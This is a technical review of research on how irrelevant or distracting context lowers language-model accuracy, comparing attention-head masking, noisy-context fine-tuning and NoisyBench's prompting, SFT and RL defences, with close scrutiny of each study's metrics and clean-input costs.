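Turning heads off also affects clean inputs, because the heads stay off whatever the prompt contains. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation, each with a few examples in the prompt, fell by 0.2 to 3 points. Results on some factual questions without distractors changed much more. The proportion of questions with the right answer among the model's top three tokens fell from 88.5% to 83.0% for the continents of landmarks, but rose from 38% to 84% for the outside colours of fruits. The tests were small, but changes of this size suggest that not all the side effects are minor.

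Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of fact, ranging from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. A defence that needed a separate set for each type would be impractical, since real prompts mix many types. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched using a mixture of 19 types of fact and found a single set of 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that worked across all of them. Of these, 75 also appeared in at least one of the single-type sets, so the single-type searches had apparently been finding many of the same heads.

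The shared set also kept the model's performance close to normal on questions without distractors, while the heads found for single types of fact caused larger losses on average. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one type of fact also picks up heads that help to recall that type. A head selected across many types is more likely to be involved only in copying.

However, their measure of success is generous. The distractor narrows the score gap between the right answer and the distracting word, and the measure is the percentage of that loss an edit restores. The shared set restored 146% on average, so the right answer led by more than it had on the clean prompt. Zheng and Shi included only cases where the distractor had clearly narrowed the gap, which leaves out cases where the context helped. They tested some useful context, such as example translations, but not retrieved documents. A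 model that is less likely to repeat words from its context could do worse when one of those words is the answer.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search from single tokens to whole sentences. It looks for heads that make the model more likely to repeat a sentence from the context than to give the response it would have given without it.

### Why the right answer loses support

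Copying raises the score of wrong words, but it doesn't explain why the score of "Berlin" falls after a sentence such as "Computers are useful". Kukreja and colleagues traced this drop through the five open models introduced earlier.

The model still had its information about Germany. In early and middle layers, a model adds associated facts to each word's list of numbers, and the irrelevant sentence left the measured support for words related to Germany effectively unchanged. The model also added associations to "Computers". Heads in the middle layers that look for the answer gave about 1% of their attention to the irrelevant text, compared with 19% to 27% for an answer stated in the context.

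The loss appeared mainly in later heads. Kukreja and colleagues scored each head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer, and they called the highest-scoring ones intrusion heads. When the prompt contained only the question, these heads attended to the question and to a marker at the start of the text. When irrelevant text came before the question, 9% to 25% of their attention moved to it, depending on the model.

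Because an attention head's weights sum to 1, attention to the context leaves less for everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' direct support for the right answer fell by 2.95. Only 0.04 of that came from the context words, and nearly all of it came from weaker contributions by the question. The words about computers lowered support for "Berlin" mainly by taking attention away from the words that supported it.

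The same measure fell by only 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the answer's overall score dropped by 1.45. Most of the attention that moved to the context in Llama came from the start marker, so the question lost little. This explanation therefore fits GPT-2 XL much better than Llama.

Intrusion heads and entrainment heads appear to be different. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Chance alone would produce no overlap about half the time, so the heads' positions in the network are better evidence. 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

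### A broad edit removes good context too

The diagnostic edit described earlier, which gives the middle attention layers the output they would have for the bare question, shows how closely harm and help can be tied together. It removes the effects of irrelevant and golden context alike:

| Model | Loss recovered, short irrelevant text | Loss recovered, long irrelevant text | Benefit of golden context removed |
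|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no loss to recover | none | 33% |

The percentages refer to the right answer's score. In four of the five models, the edit recovered 41% to 90% of the loss and removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. In Llama and GPT-2 XL, the share of the benefit it removed was larger than the share of the loss it recovered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short text had raised the score, so there was no loss to recover, and with the long text the edit brought no measurable recovery.

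This is direct evidence of a trade-off, at least for an edit this broad. The middle layers' output carries the effects of both kinds of context, and replacing all of it can't separate them. Stopping the same heads from attending to the context at the answer position raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17, so much of the damage must reach them by other routes.

### Masking about ten heads

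Kukreja and colleagues then narrowed the target to about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads. They selected these by ranking the intrusion heads and excluding those that also retrieve answers from golden context. A mask stops the selected heads from attending to the context at the position where the model predicts the answer.

The mask does more than delete what the heads read. Suppose a head gives a quarter of its attention to the context and nothing else changes. The information it takes from the question then shrinks to three quarters of its normal strength. Once the mask blocks the context, the remaining weights must again sum to 1, so each grows by a factor of 4/3, and the question regains its full strength. In general,

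masked output = U / (1 − a)

where U is the part of the head's output that comes from outside the context, and a is the share of attention on the context.

Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads on simple factual questions and used the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems, HotpotQA, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts. The mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. A mask on the top 20 heads, including those that also retrieve answers, recovered only 30.5%, evidently because it also kept the model from reading useful text.

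The 57% is less certain than it looks. It includes 63.3% for PubMedQA, while the paper's appendix gives 45.3% when every tested condition counts equally. Using that figure would lower the overall average to about 52%. The benefit also varied greatly with the amount of noise. On HotpotQA, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No irrelevant passages, no mask | 4 added, without → with mask | 6 added, without → with mask | 8 added, without → with mask |
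|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% → 44% | 22% → 56% | 18% → 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% → 42% | 30% → 59% | 24% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% → 46% | 26% → 48% | 22% → 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% → 36% | 22% → 40% | 18% → 38% |

The mask was very effective against six or eight irrelevant passages but did almost nothing against four. With the mask, all four models scored higher with six irrelevant passages than with four, which is hard to explain because the extra passages contain no evidence. In some conditions with little noise, the mask lowered accuracy. On PubMedQA, adding one irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, but applying the mask lowered it to 57%.

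On simple factual questions, the ten-head mask raised the right answer's score in Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.009 to 0.015, less than 1% of the drop caused by the irrelevant text. A change that small can't account for the 29-point gain on HotpotQA. Small effects may add up over longer prompts and answers, but the experiments don't establish this, so the large gains need to be replicated independently.

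Kukreja and colleagues also report an edit that recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The edit copies the model's entire internal state at the answer position from a run on the clean prompt and inserts it near the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, only two of the 32 layers come after that point, so the edit nearly reproduces the clean run's answer. It is useful for locating the damage, but it requires the clean prompt, and anyone who has that could use it instead of the edit.

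### What the mask costs on clean inputs

The mask does not lower accuracy on a bare question, because there is no context to block. There is little evidence about clean inputs that include helpful context. Among the four tasks, the paper reports a masked score without distractors only for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where accuracy stayed at 72%. Even that score may have stayed the same simply because the mask had nothing to block. This would be true if the mask covered only the added distractor passages, but the paper's phrase "context positions" is ambiguous.

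When golden context stated the answer to a simple factual question, masking 20 intrusion heads lowered the right answer's probability by about 1% to 2% of its value. Masking heads that specialise in retrieving answers lowered it by 7% to 17%, so choosing the heads carefully preserved most of the benefit of golden context. In a similar comparison, masking 14 to 17 intrusion heads reduced the right answer's score by 0.03 to 0.23, while golden context had raised it by 0.5 to 1.0. The largest reduction was in Qwen2.5-7B, where masking also made results slightly worse under irrelevant context.

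Real prompts often contain useful and irrelevant passages together. When Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant text and a golden sentence before the same factual question, masking the whole context lowered the right answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They also tested masking only the irrelevant text, but that requires someone to identify that text in advance. Otherwise, a developer marks where the context begins and ends, and the mask covers everything in between, relevant or not. The defence in *EXCISE* separates relevant from irrelevant text, with the small loss of accuracy on clean inputs described earlier.

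The mask also requires access to the model's internal computation, and its heads must be selected again for each model. Kukreja and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy only in base models of about 7 billion parameters, which have had no chat training. The chat-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B shared six of its top ten heads with the base version. In the chat-trained version, the mask showed no clear benefit on simple factual questions, changing the right answer's score by +0.006 after a short irrelevant text and −0.017 after a long one.

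## What does fine-tuning on noisy contexts do to accuracy on clean ones?

To use filters or attention masks, someone has to decide in advance what counts as noise or which heads to block. With fine-tuning, the model learns this from examples. The suspected drawbacks are that it will also give less weight to useful context and lose other skills.

### Building the training set

The basic recipe has three steps:

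1. Collect questions with known answers and find useful context for them.
2. In a chosen share of the examples, replace the useful context with distractors or add distractors to it.
3. Train the model to give the original answers.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. Llama-2-13B correctly named Steve Burton as the actor who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*, but got the question wrong when a search added a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. A training example for this problem would contain the question, the misleading passage and the right answer.

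If a share s of the examples contain only distractors, training minimises

average loss = (1 − s) × loss with useful context + s × loss with distractors

When the model can tell useful passages from distractors, it can make both losses small, and the value of s hardly matters. Otherwise, s affects how much the model relies on a doubtful passage. Suppose a passage has features that are four times as common in useful passages as in distractors. If 20% of the training passages are distractors, the probability that this passage is useful is 94%. That falls to 80% with 50% distractors and to 31% with 90%. A model trained mostly on distractors may therefore discount passages that would usually be reliable in practice.

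The developer also chooses how closely the distractors resemble useful text, how many to put in each example, and whether to train all the weights or only a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They also choose where the target answers come from. Many datasets supply them, but questions that need several steps may have only a final answer. For multi-step questions, Yoran and colleagues had a larger model, code-davinci-002, write out the intermediate steps without any passages in its prompt. They kept the steps that matched the dataset's own intermediate answers. Where the dataset had none, they kept a solution only if five attempts all reached the right answer. Other methods use the model's own answers to clean prompts as targets.

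Training on a correct answer can also do harm when the passage is irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer, because the example rewards guessing. Yoran and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping single-step questions that code-davinci-002 could not answer, although the smaller model they trained may not have known all the remaining answers.

### Two baselines

The clean cost of fine-tuning depends on the baseline, which could be the untouched model or the same model fine-tuned on the same task with clean context. The two comparisons are related as follows:

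noise-tuned − untouched = (clean-tuned − untouched) + (noise-tuned − clean-tuned)

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on the task, and the second is the effect of adding noise to the training contexts. A developer who plans to fine-tune anyway needs only the second, while one who is deciding whether to fine-tune needs the sum.

The two baselines gave very different results in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2024). Shen and colleagues fine-tuned five models from 2023: Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. They used five sets of questions, on general knowledge, shop products, science, facts spread over several passages, and topics in an ongoing conversation. Each set had about 3,000 training examples and 200 test questions. For each distractor, they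 took a search system's ten highest-ranked passages and chose the one that shared the fewest words with the answer.

The table gives averages over all five models and all five tests, with all of each model's weights trained. The score is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The clean inputs include a helpful passage.

| Training | Score with a helpful passage | Score with a distracting passage |
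|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 31.0% |
| Helpful passages only | 70.7% | 23.3% |
| 20% distracting passages | 71.7% | 37.6% |
| 50% distracting passages | 70.7% | 40.0% |

Fine-tuning with 50% distractors raised the model's score on clean contexts by 16 points. Fine-tuning on helpful passages alone raised it just as much, so none of the gain came from the noise. Much of the gain came from learning the format of the task. For example, the product questions came with data in a computer format that models handled badly when they had not been fine-tuned.

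Training only on helpful passages also made the models more vulnerable to noise, lowering their average score with a distracting passage from 31.0% to 23.3%. The passages in this training always contained the answer, so the models learned to rely on them. The improvement in noisy scores from noisy training therefore looks nearly twice as large when measured against clean fine-tuning (17 points) as against no fine-tuning (9 points).

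LoRA gave similar results. With a helpful passage, the average score was 71.0% after training on helpful passages only, 71.6% after training with 20% distractors and 70.2% after training with 50%. With a distracting passage, the score rose from 26.6% to 37.0% and then 39.5% as the share of distractors in training increased. Shen and colleagues chose the best of many learning rates for every run, so a developer who trains once with a standard learning rate may do worse.

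### A loss that the average hides

The table shows no average loss of clean accuracy from noisy training partly because of one result on MuSiQue, whose questions each need at least two passages. Training Llama-2-7B on helpful passages alone lowered its clean score there from 43.6% to 32.7%, while training with 50% distractors raised it to 51.4%. Without this result, training with 50% distractors lowered the average clean score by 0.8 points compared with training on helpful passages only.

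The two larger Vicuna models did lose accuracy on MuSiQue. After training with 50% distractors, their clean scores were 4.4 to 6.6 points lower than after training on helpful passages only, whether training updated all the weights or used LoRA. With 20% distractors, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.5. This fits the earlier calculation that wrongly rejecting passages lowers accuracy more when a question needs several of them. But with 200 test questions, a difference of 5 points could be due to chance.

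A moderate share of distractors may therefore be better when most inputs are clean. When all weights were trained, raising the share from 20% to 50% lowered the average clean score by 1.0 point and raised the noisy score by 2.3. By the break-even formula, the larger share is better only if more than about 31% of inputs are noisy. Because the differences are small, this figure is only a rough guide.

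Even after training with 50% distractors, the models did not fully ignore them. Models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested without passages averaged 44.4%, while the noise-trained models averaged 40.0% when given a distracting passage. The gap was about 3 points on the general, product and science questions, and about 7 on MuSiQue and the conversations.

### Training with a thousand questions

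The earlier study by Yoran and colleagues, which produced the RetRobust model, found that a small training set can be enough. They trained Llama-2-13B with a form of LoRA on 1,000 single-step questions from Natural Questions, 500 multi-step questions from 2WikiMQA, or 414 multi-step yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Each run took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

At each step of an example, the training passage was equally likely to be Google's top result, its lowest-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The comparison model was trained on top results only. In the table, the clean condition supplies the top result, which is usually but not always helpful, and the noisy condition supplies a random passage. The model without fine-tuning saw a few worked examples without passages. The scores for 2WikiMQA give partial credit.

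| Test | Passage | Untouched | Trained on top results | Trained on mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Top result | 41.0% | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| Natural Questions | Random | 28.2% | 31.4% | 33.8% |
| 2WikiMQA | Top result | 56.0% | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| 2WikiMQA | Random | 27.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| StrategyQA | Top result | 62.1% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| StrategyQA | Random | 58.4% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

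Training on mixed passages instead of top results changed the clean score by −0.6, +0.2 and +1.1 points. The 0.6-point drop is no larger than the variation between the three training runs behind each figure. When the model was given random passages, training on mixed passages raised the score by 2.4 to 4.1 points.

In Yoran and colleagues' experiments, unlike in Shen and colleagues', "clean" training did not make the model worse on noise. One likely reason is that the top search result sometimes misses the answer, so the "clean" training set already contained some noise. The noisy passages also differed, since Yoran and colleagues' random ones were about other questions, while Shen and colleagues used hard distractors.

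The same study tested a training-free filter on the model without fine-tuning. If a small second model judged that the passage did not support the proposed answer, the system used an answer produced without the passage. On 2WikiMQA, the filter raised the score with random passages from 27.0% to 32.0%, but lowered the score with the top result from 56.0% to 39.9%. On these figures, the filter would be worth using only if more than three quarters of the passages were random. The fine-tuned model did better than the filtered one in both conditions. Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the filter had rejected a passage that led to the right answer, and found that the small model had misjudged the passage in about half of them.

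Worked examples in the prompt could also make the model rely too much on the passages it was given. On Natural Questions with random passages, the model without fine-tuning scored 28.2% when its worked examples contained no passages, but 17.2% when each contained a top search result.

### How hard should the distractors be?

A model trained on distractors that are too easy to recognise may learn only to dismiss obvious nonsense. GSM-DC, the set of artificial arithmetic problems from *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, allows a more controlled test. In a typical problem, a campus has three supermarkets of one brand, a science park has one more than that of another brand, and the model must find the second number. The distractors are further statements about supermarkets, in the same form. A two-step problem has at most two distractors under light noise, three or four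 under medium, and five or more under hard.

The researchers trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. A solution counted as right only if every equation in it was correct. The clean test problems have no distractors but keep everything needed to solve them.

| Training problems | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0% | 35.9% |
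| Light noise | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Medium noise | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Hard noise | 82.3% | 78.0% |
| Mixture of noise levels | 78.1% | 73.2% |

Compared with fine-tuning the same model on clean problems, fine-tuning on problems with hard noise more than doubled accuracy on noisy problems without measurably reducing accuracy on clean ones. The 0.3-point gain in clean accuracy is too small to be meaningful, even with 4,200 clean test problems.

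Fine-tuning on light noise lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points. This is odd because some light problems contain no distractors, so this training set is the closest to the clean one and should have caused the smallest loss. The paper's explanation for the success of hard noise, its difficult distractors, doesn't explain why a little noise should be worse than none. The test set is large enough to rule out an unlucky sample. Possible explanations are chance variation between training runs or some difference between the training sets besides the distractors. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help to tell these apart. Until then, the finding that hard noise didn't reduce clean accuracy is more convincing than the finding that light noise did.

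The researchers also tested whether the training set should include clean problems. On noisy test problems, a model trained only on noisy problems scored 73.2%, one trained on both clean and noisy problems scored 70.0%, and one trained only on clean problems scored 35.9%. Because the test problems were noisy, these results can't show whether adding clean problems to the training set would protect accuracy on clean ones.

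The choice between full training and LoRA mattered more here than in the studies of retrieved passages. Full training did substantially better than LoRA when the training data was clean, and the gap narrowed when the data contained noise. The choice may have mattered more because the model had to learn a new and rigid way of writing solutions, while the question-answering models mainly had to adapt skills they already had.

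Evidence from retrieval also favours training on hard distractors. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on passages selected as especially likely to mislead a model. In the best case, accuracy was 7.5% higher than that of the baseline, which was again a fine-tuned model, trained on ordinary retrieval data.

### How much corruption is too much?

Noisy training data can vary in the amount of noise in each example as well as in the share of noisy examples, and Garg and Beck (2026) varied the amount over a wide range in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. In their main experiment, they trained a 10-layer transformer with only four million parameters from scratch to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. They then fine-tuned all its weights on sequences with a fixed percentage of the numbers replaced by zeros, using the original numbers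 as targets.

Before this fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning at 50% corruption, accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% of the numbers were corrupted. Fine-tuning at 70% corruption gave a smaller improvement. The clean sequences in the table have no numbers missing.

| Corruption during fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Intact neighbouring pairs per training sequence |
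|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 149 |
| 50% | 99.7% | about 37 |
| 70% | 92.2% | about 13 |
| 90% | 60.0% | about 1 |

The last column, calculated for sequences of 150 numbers, may explain the sharp drop. The simplest way to continue a sequence is to find the step between neighbouring numbers. This method works on clean sequences and still works at 50% corruption, because many neighbouring pairs remain intact. At 90%, there is usually one intact pair or none, so the model has to rely on numbers that are far apart. Training for that situation may overwrite the simpler method. The fine-tuning data also contained no clean sequences, so training did not reward the model for keeping that method. Adding some would test whether the accuracy loss at high corruption is avoidable.

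The baseline in this experiment is the model without fine-tuning. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on clean sequences, but the baseline had already reached 99.9% accuracy on them, so more clean training could hardly have helped.

Garg and Beck also looked for a change inside the model. They took the model's internal state for a clean sequence and moved it a fraction α of the way towards the state for the corrupted one. For small changes, the score of the right answer should follow

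change in score ≈ α × slope + ½ × α² × curvature

The difference between the true change and the slope term alone measures how far the response departs from a straight line. At the full distance (α = 1), this difference was about eight times as large for sequences the model got wrong as for those it got right. Fine-tuning reduced the difference relative to the distance moved, most at around 50% corruption. This is consistent with training that makes the model respond more evenly to disturbances around a clean input without changing its answer to that input. This correlation doesn't prove that the straighter response caused the robustness.

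The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a full language model, were less consistent. Garg and Beck fine-tuned it on text with missing words, replaced words, scrambled spelling or inserted sentences. This generally made it more robust, but no single level of corruption worked best in every case. Robustness improved most clearly on questions about a passage and under the three kinds of corruption that damage words. It improved less on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. There was little room to improve on inserted sentences because the model already handled them well before fine-tuning.

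Those inserted sentences were very easy distractors, such as "Fish swim." More importantly, damaged words and added text are different problems. One science question asked which skin surface would produce the most heat when George rubbed his hands together. With half of the text deleted, it became "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" A model can answer that only by guessing what is missing, with help from the answer options. An added passage leaves all the evidence in place, and the model has to ignore the passage. The steep loss of accuracy above 50% corruption therefore doesn't imply that training on a set with 70% distracting passages would reduce accuracy as much.

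Fine-tuning on text with damaged wording does not always lower accuracy on clean inputs. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) removed or shuffled words in the instructions used to train models to follow requests, and performance on standard tests improved in some cases. This study also concerns damaged wording rather than irrelevant context.

### Ordinary training can increase sensitivity

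Shen and colleagues' models became more sensitive to distractors after training on helpful passages only. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues compared two open models before and after post-training, measuring how irrelevant text changed accuracy on each MMLU question. The clean condition was the question without any context.

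| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change with noise | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, before | 58.5% | −0.5 | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, after | 78.5% | −0.1 | 8.4% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 72.5% | −1.0 | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 73.8% | −4.5 | 6.3% | 21.3% |

Post-training made Gemma 20 points more accurate on clean questions, and noise barely changed its average accuracy. But on the 10% of questions that noise harmed most, the drop in accuracy grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points after post-training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average drop in accuracy from noise grew as well.

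Part of this increase may come from greater confidence. Zhang and colleagues scored these models by the probability they gave to the right option, rather than by counting right answers. If noise lowers that probability from 60% to 40%, the measured fall is 20 points. If a more confident model goes from 95% to 5%, the fall is 90 points, although in each case one answer may have changed from right to wrong. Counting how many answers noise changes before and after post-training would show how much of the increase is real.

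OLMo-3's developers publish versions of the models from every stage of training, so the stages can be compared. As OLMo-3-7B trained on general text, both its accuracy and its sensitivity to irrelevant context increased. During midtraining, the next stage, which uses more selected data, sensitivity jumped and then settled at a lower level, while accuracy kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning changed clean accuracy only modestly but made the model substantially less stable. Preference training then raised both accuracy and instability.

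Greater accuracy did not always bring greater sensitivity, though. Zhang and colleagues midtrained the same early version of OLMo-3 on different data. Data rich in mathematics and code raised accuracy from 25.4% to 43.1% and lowered worst-tail degradation from 17.7% to 16.1%. Data rich in questions and answers raised accuracy to 44.9% and worst-tail degradation to 20.0%. The developers' final mixture reached 47.4% accuracy, with worst-tail degradation of 22.1%. These runs suggest that the choice of data matters, but they were not designed to isolate the cause.

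None of these stages was a defence against noise, so they don't measure how much accuracy on clean contexts such a defence loses, but they do affect the baseline. A chat model may already be more sensitive to noise than the text predictor it came from, and further fine-tuning on clean examples may make it more so. Noisy training would then partly reverse the sensitivity that earlier training had added.

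### Do the gains carry over?

A defence is more useful if it works against noise the developer did not anticipate. On GSM-DC, training on hard noise carried over well to easier noise. The model scored 78.4% with light distractors, 79.2% with medium and 76.3% with hard. After training on light noise, it scored only 67.2%, 66.6% and 60.6%, respectively. All the distractors came from the same templates, so the test varied the amount of noise more than the kind.

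On noisy problems with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in the training set, the model trained on hard noise solved 18.6%. The model trained on clean problems solved 13.2%, and the one trained on light noise solved 6.9%. Accuracy was also below 20% on clean problems of this length, so the main difficulty was the number of steps rather than the distractors.

For new tasks, Yoran and colleagues trained their model on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together and tested it on Bamboogle, a set of 120 multi-step questions:

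| Passage on Bamboogle | Untouched | Trained on top results | Trained on mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 68.0% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Random | 39.5% | 38.4% | 43.6% |

Fine-tuning on mixed passages raised the clean score by 3.4 points compared with fine-tuning on top results, but lowered it by 3.3 points compared with the model without fine-tuning. The loss is uncertain because the test is small and because the model without fine-tuning had four worked examples, while the fine-tuned models had one.

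If the loss is real, noise probably didn't cause it. Yoran and colleagues also fine-tuned a version without any passages, and therefore without distractors. On Bamboogle questions without passages, it scored 40.8%, compared with 47.4% for the model without fine-tuning. The likelier causes are the narrow training set and fewer worked examples.

On Fermi, a set of estimation questions such as how many high fives LeBron James has given, mixed training raised the untouched model's score from 27.4% to 29.2% with the top result and from 22.1% to 27.6% with a random passage. Training on top results alone did about as well, at 29.6% and 27.9%, so including distractors in training brought no measurable gain.

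Neither Yoran and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested their noise-trained models on questions with no passage, so the small losses in clean accuracy they found apply only when context is present. They also did not test unrelated skills, where the kind of forgetting Lee and colleagues reported would appear.

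## How do prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compare on the same test?

The experiments described so far used different models, questions and noise, so they can't show which kind of defence works best. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on a single benchmark, NoisyBench, and RL performed best. But some of the published numbers are wrong or contradict each other, and there is little evidence about accuracy on clean inputs.

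### What NoisyBench tests

NoisyBench combines 11 existing datasets. Three contain questions about retrieved documents, three test reasoning in logic, mathematics and science, and three test what the paper calls alignment, such as whether a model relies on stereotypes. The other two come from TauBench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline and uses tools to carry out requests.

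Each of the 2,766 questions appears in a clean version and with three kinds of noise: random documents, random chat history and hard distractors. The noisy versions add 100 random documents or 20 old chats to a question, and on all but one dataset most distractors exceed 12,000 tokens. For the document questions, the hard distractors are misleading passages from the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the distractors for the other questions, and a filtering step removed any that changed or revealed the answer.

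In one question, store security guards were talking to a Latino bartender and a Caucasian psychologist, and the task is to identify which of the two was not involved in theft. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The hard distractor repeats the opening sentence and adds a long story about a device that vanished from a display case.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, without any defence. Each score is an average over the 11 datasets:

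| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

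Hard distractors did the most harm to every model. On BBQ, the test of stereotypes, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5. Random text had a much smaller effect, with scores of 90.0 for random documents and 84.0 for random chats. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite the fall to 60.5 as evidence that random text can make a model misaligned.

When Lee and colleagues gave the three smallest models tools such as a search function and a calculator, the models did better on clean inputs but worse with all three kinds of noise. One likely reason is that a model working in several steps can carry an idea from a distractor into later steps. In the Qwen3 family, robustness generally improved with size, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did almost equally well.

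In NoisyBench, the clean version of a document question keeps the documents that contain the answer, while the clean version of a mathematics problem is the problem alone. An average over all 11 datasets therefore mixes two meanings of "clean", which affects what the benchmark can show about accuracy lost on clean inputs.

The scores are also not simple accuracies. Outside the TauBench tasks, Lee and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and they set k to 8 where a dataset had no standard value. If a model answers a question correctly with probability a, and its attempts are independent, then

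pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

A defence that lowered a, the accuracy of a single answer, from 50% to 40% would lower pass@8 only from 99.6% to 98.3%. Pass@8 would therefore greatly understate the loss for users who receive one answer.

### How one weak dataset can decide the average

Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores with a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The harmonic mean gives low scores far more influence than an ordinary average. For two datasets with scores of 80 and 2, the ordinary average is 41 and the harmonic mean is 3.9. Raising the lower score to 4 nearly doubles the harmonic mean, to 7.6, while raising the higher score to 100 leaves it at 3.9.

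A harmonic mean can make sense for a system that needs every skill, because a high score on one dataset can't make up for failure on another. But it exaggerates small changes near zero. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. Its score on the TauBench shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one score accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate the 6.3. The model's ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The choice of average matters less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were more even. Hard distractors lowered its harmonic mean by 38% and its ordinary average by 29%.

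### The defences

Lee and colleagues applied their defences to the three smallest models. The simplest was a retrieval-style prompt, an instruction to look through the supplied documents for relevant material before answering. This can backfire when nothing in the documents is relevant. The right answer to one BBQ question, about whether rich or poor people are incompetent, was "Not known". A model with the retrieval prompt picked out a random document about a book in which a businessman is called incompetent, and chose "poor people".

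Automated context engineering uses a language model to improve the prompt over many examples. Lee and colleagues tried three systems, with Gemini 3 doing the improving:

- GEPA rewrites the instructions after examining the results they produce.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet starts with an empty page of notes and adds to it as it works through problems.
- Agentic Context Engineering builds a "playbook" of advice, which could grow to 80,000 tokens.

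None of the three context-editing systems made the models noticeably more robust. Lee and colleagues observed that the systems often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required. The model that edits the context also has to read the noise, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it is meant to help.

For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct from Nvidia's training data for mathematics, programming, science, conversation, safety and several languages. Some questions appear alone, and others come with a hint, a distractor, or both. The hints are encyclopedia-style passages that help with the problem without stating the answer. For example, the hint for a problem about two lines that touch a parabola explains why each line must meet the curve at exactly one point and how this leads to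 an equation for the slopes.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned to reproduce the answers in the dataset along with the helpful reference. In reinforcement learning (RL), they received a reward for a correct result in a valid format. The last defence used the same RL with an additional reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE).

### How RARE's reward works

With RARE, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information in a marked section of its response. A second language model compares this section with the true reference and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

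The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question. Lee and colleagues used three per question. Each response gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step and can penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

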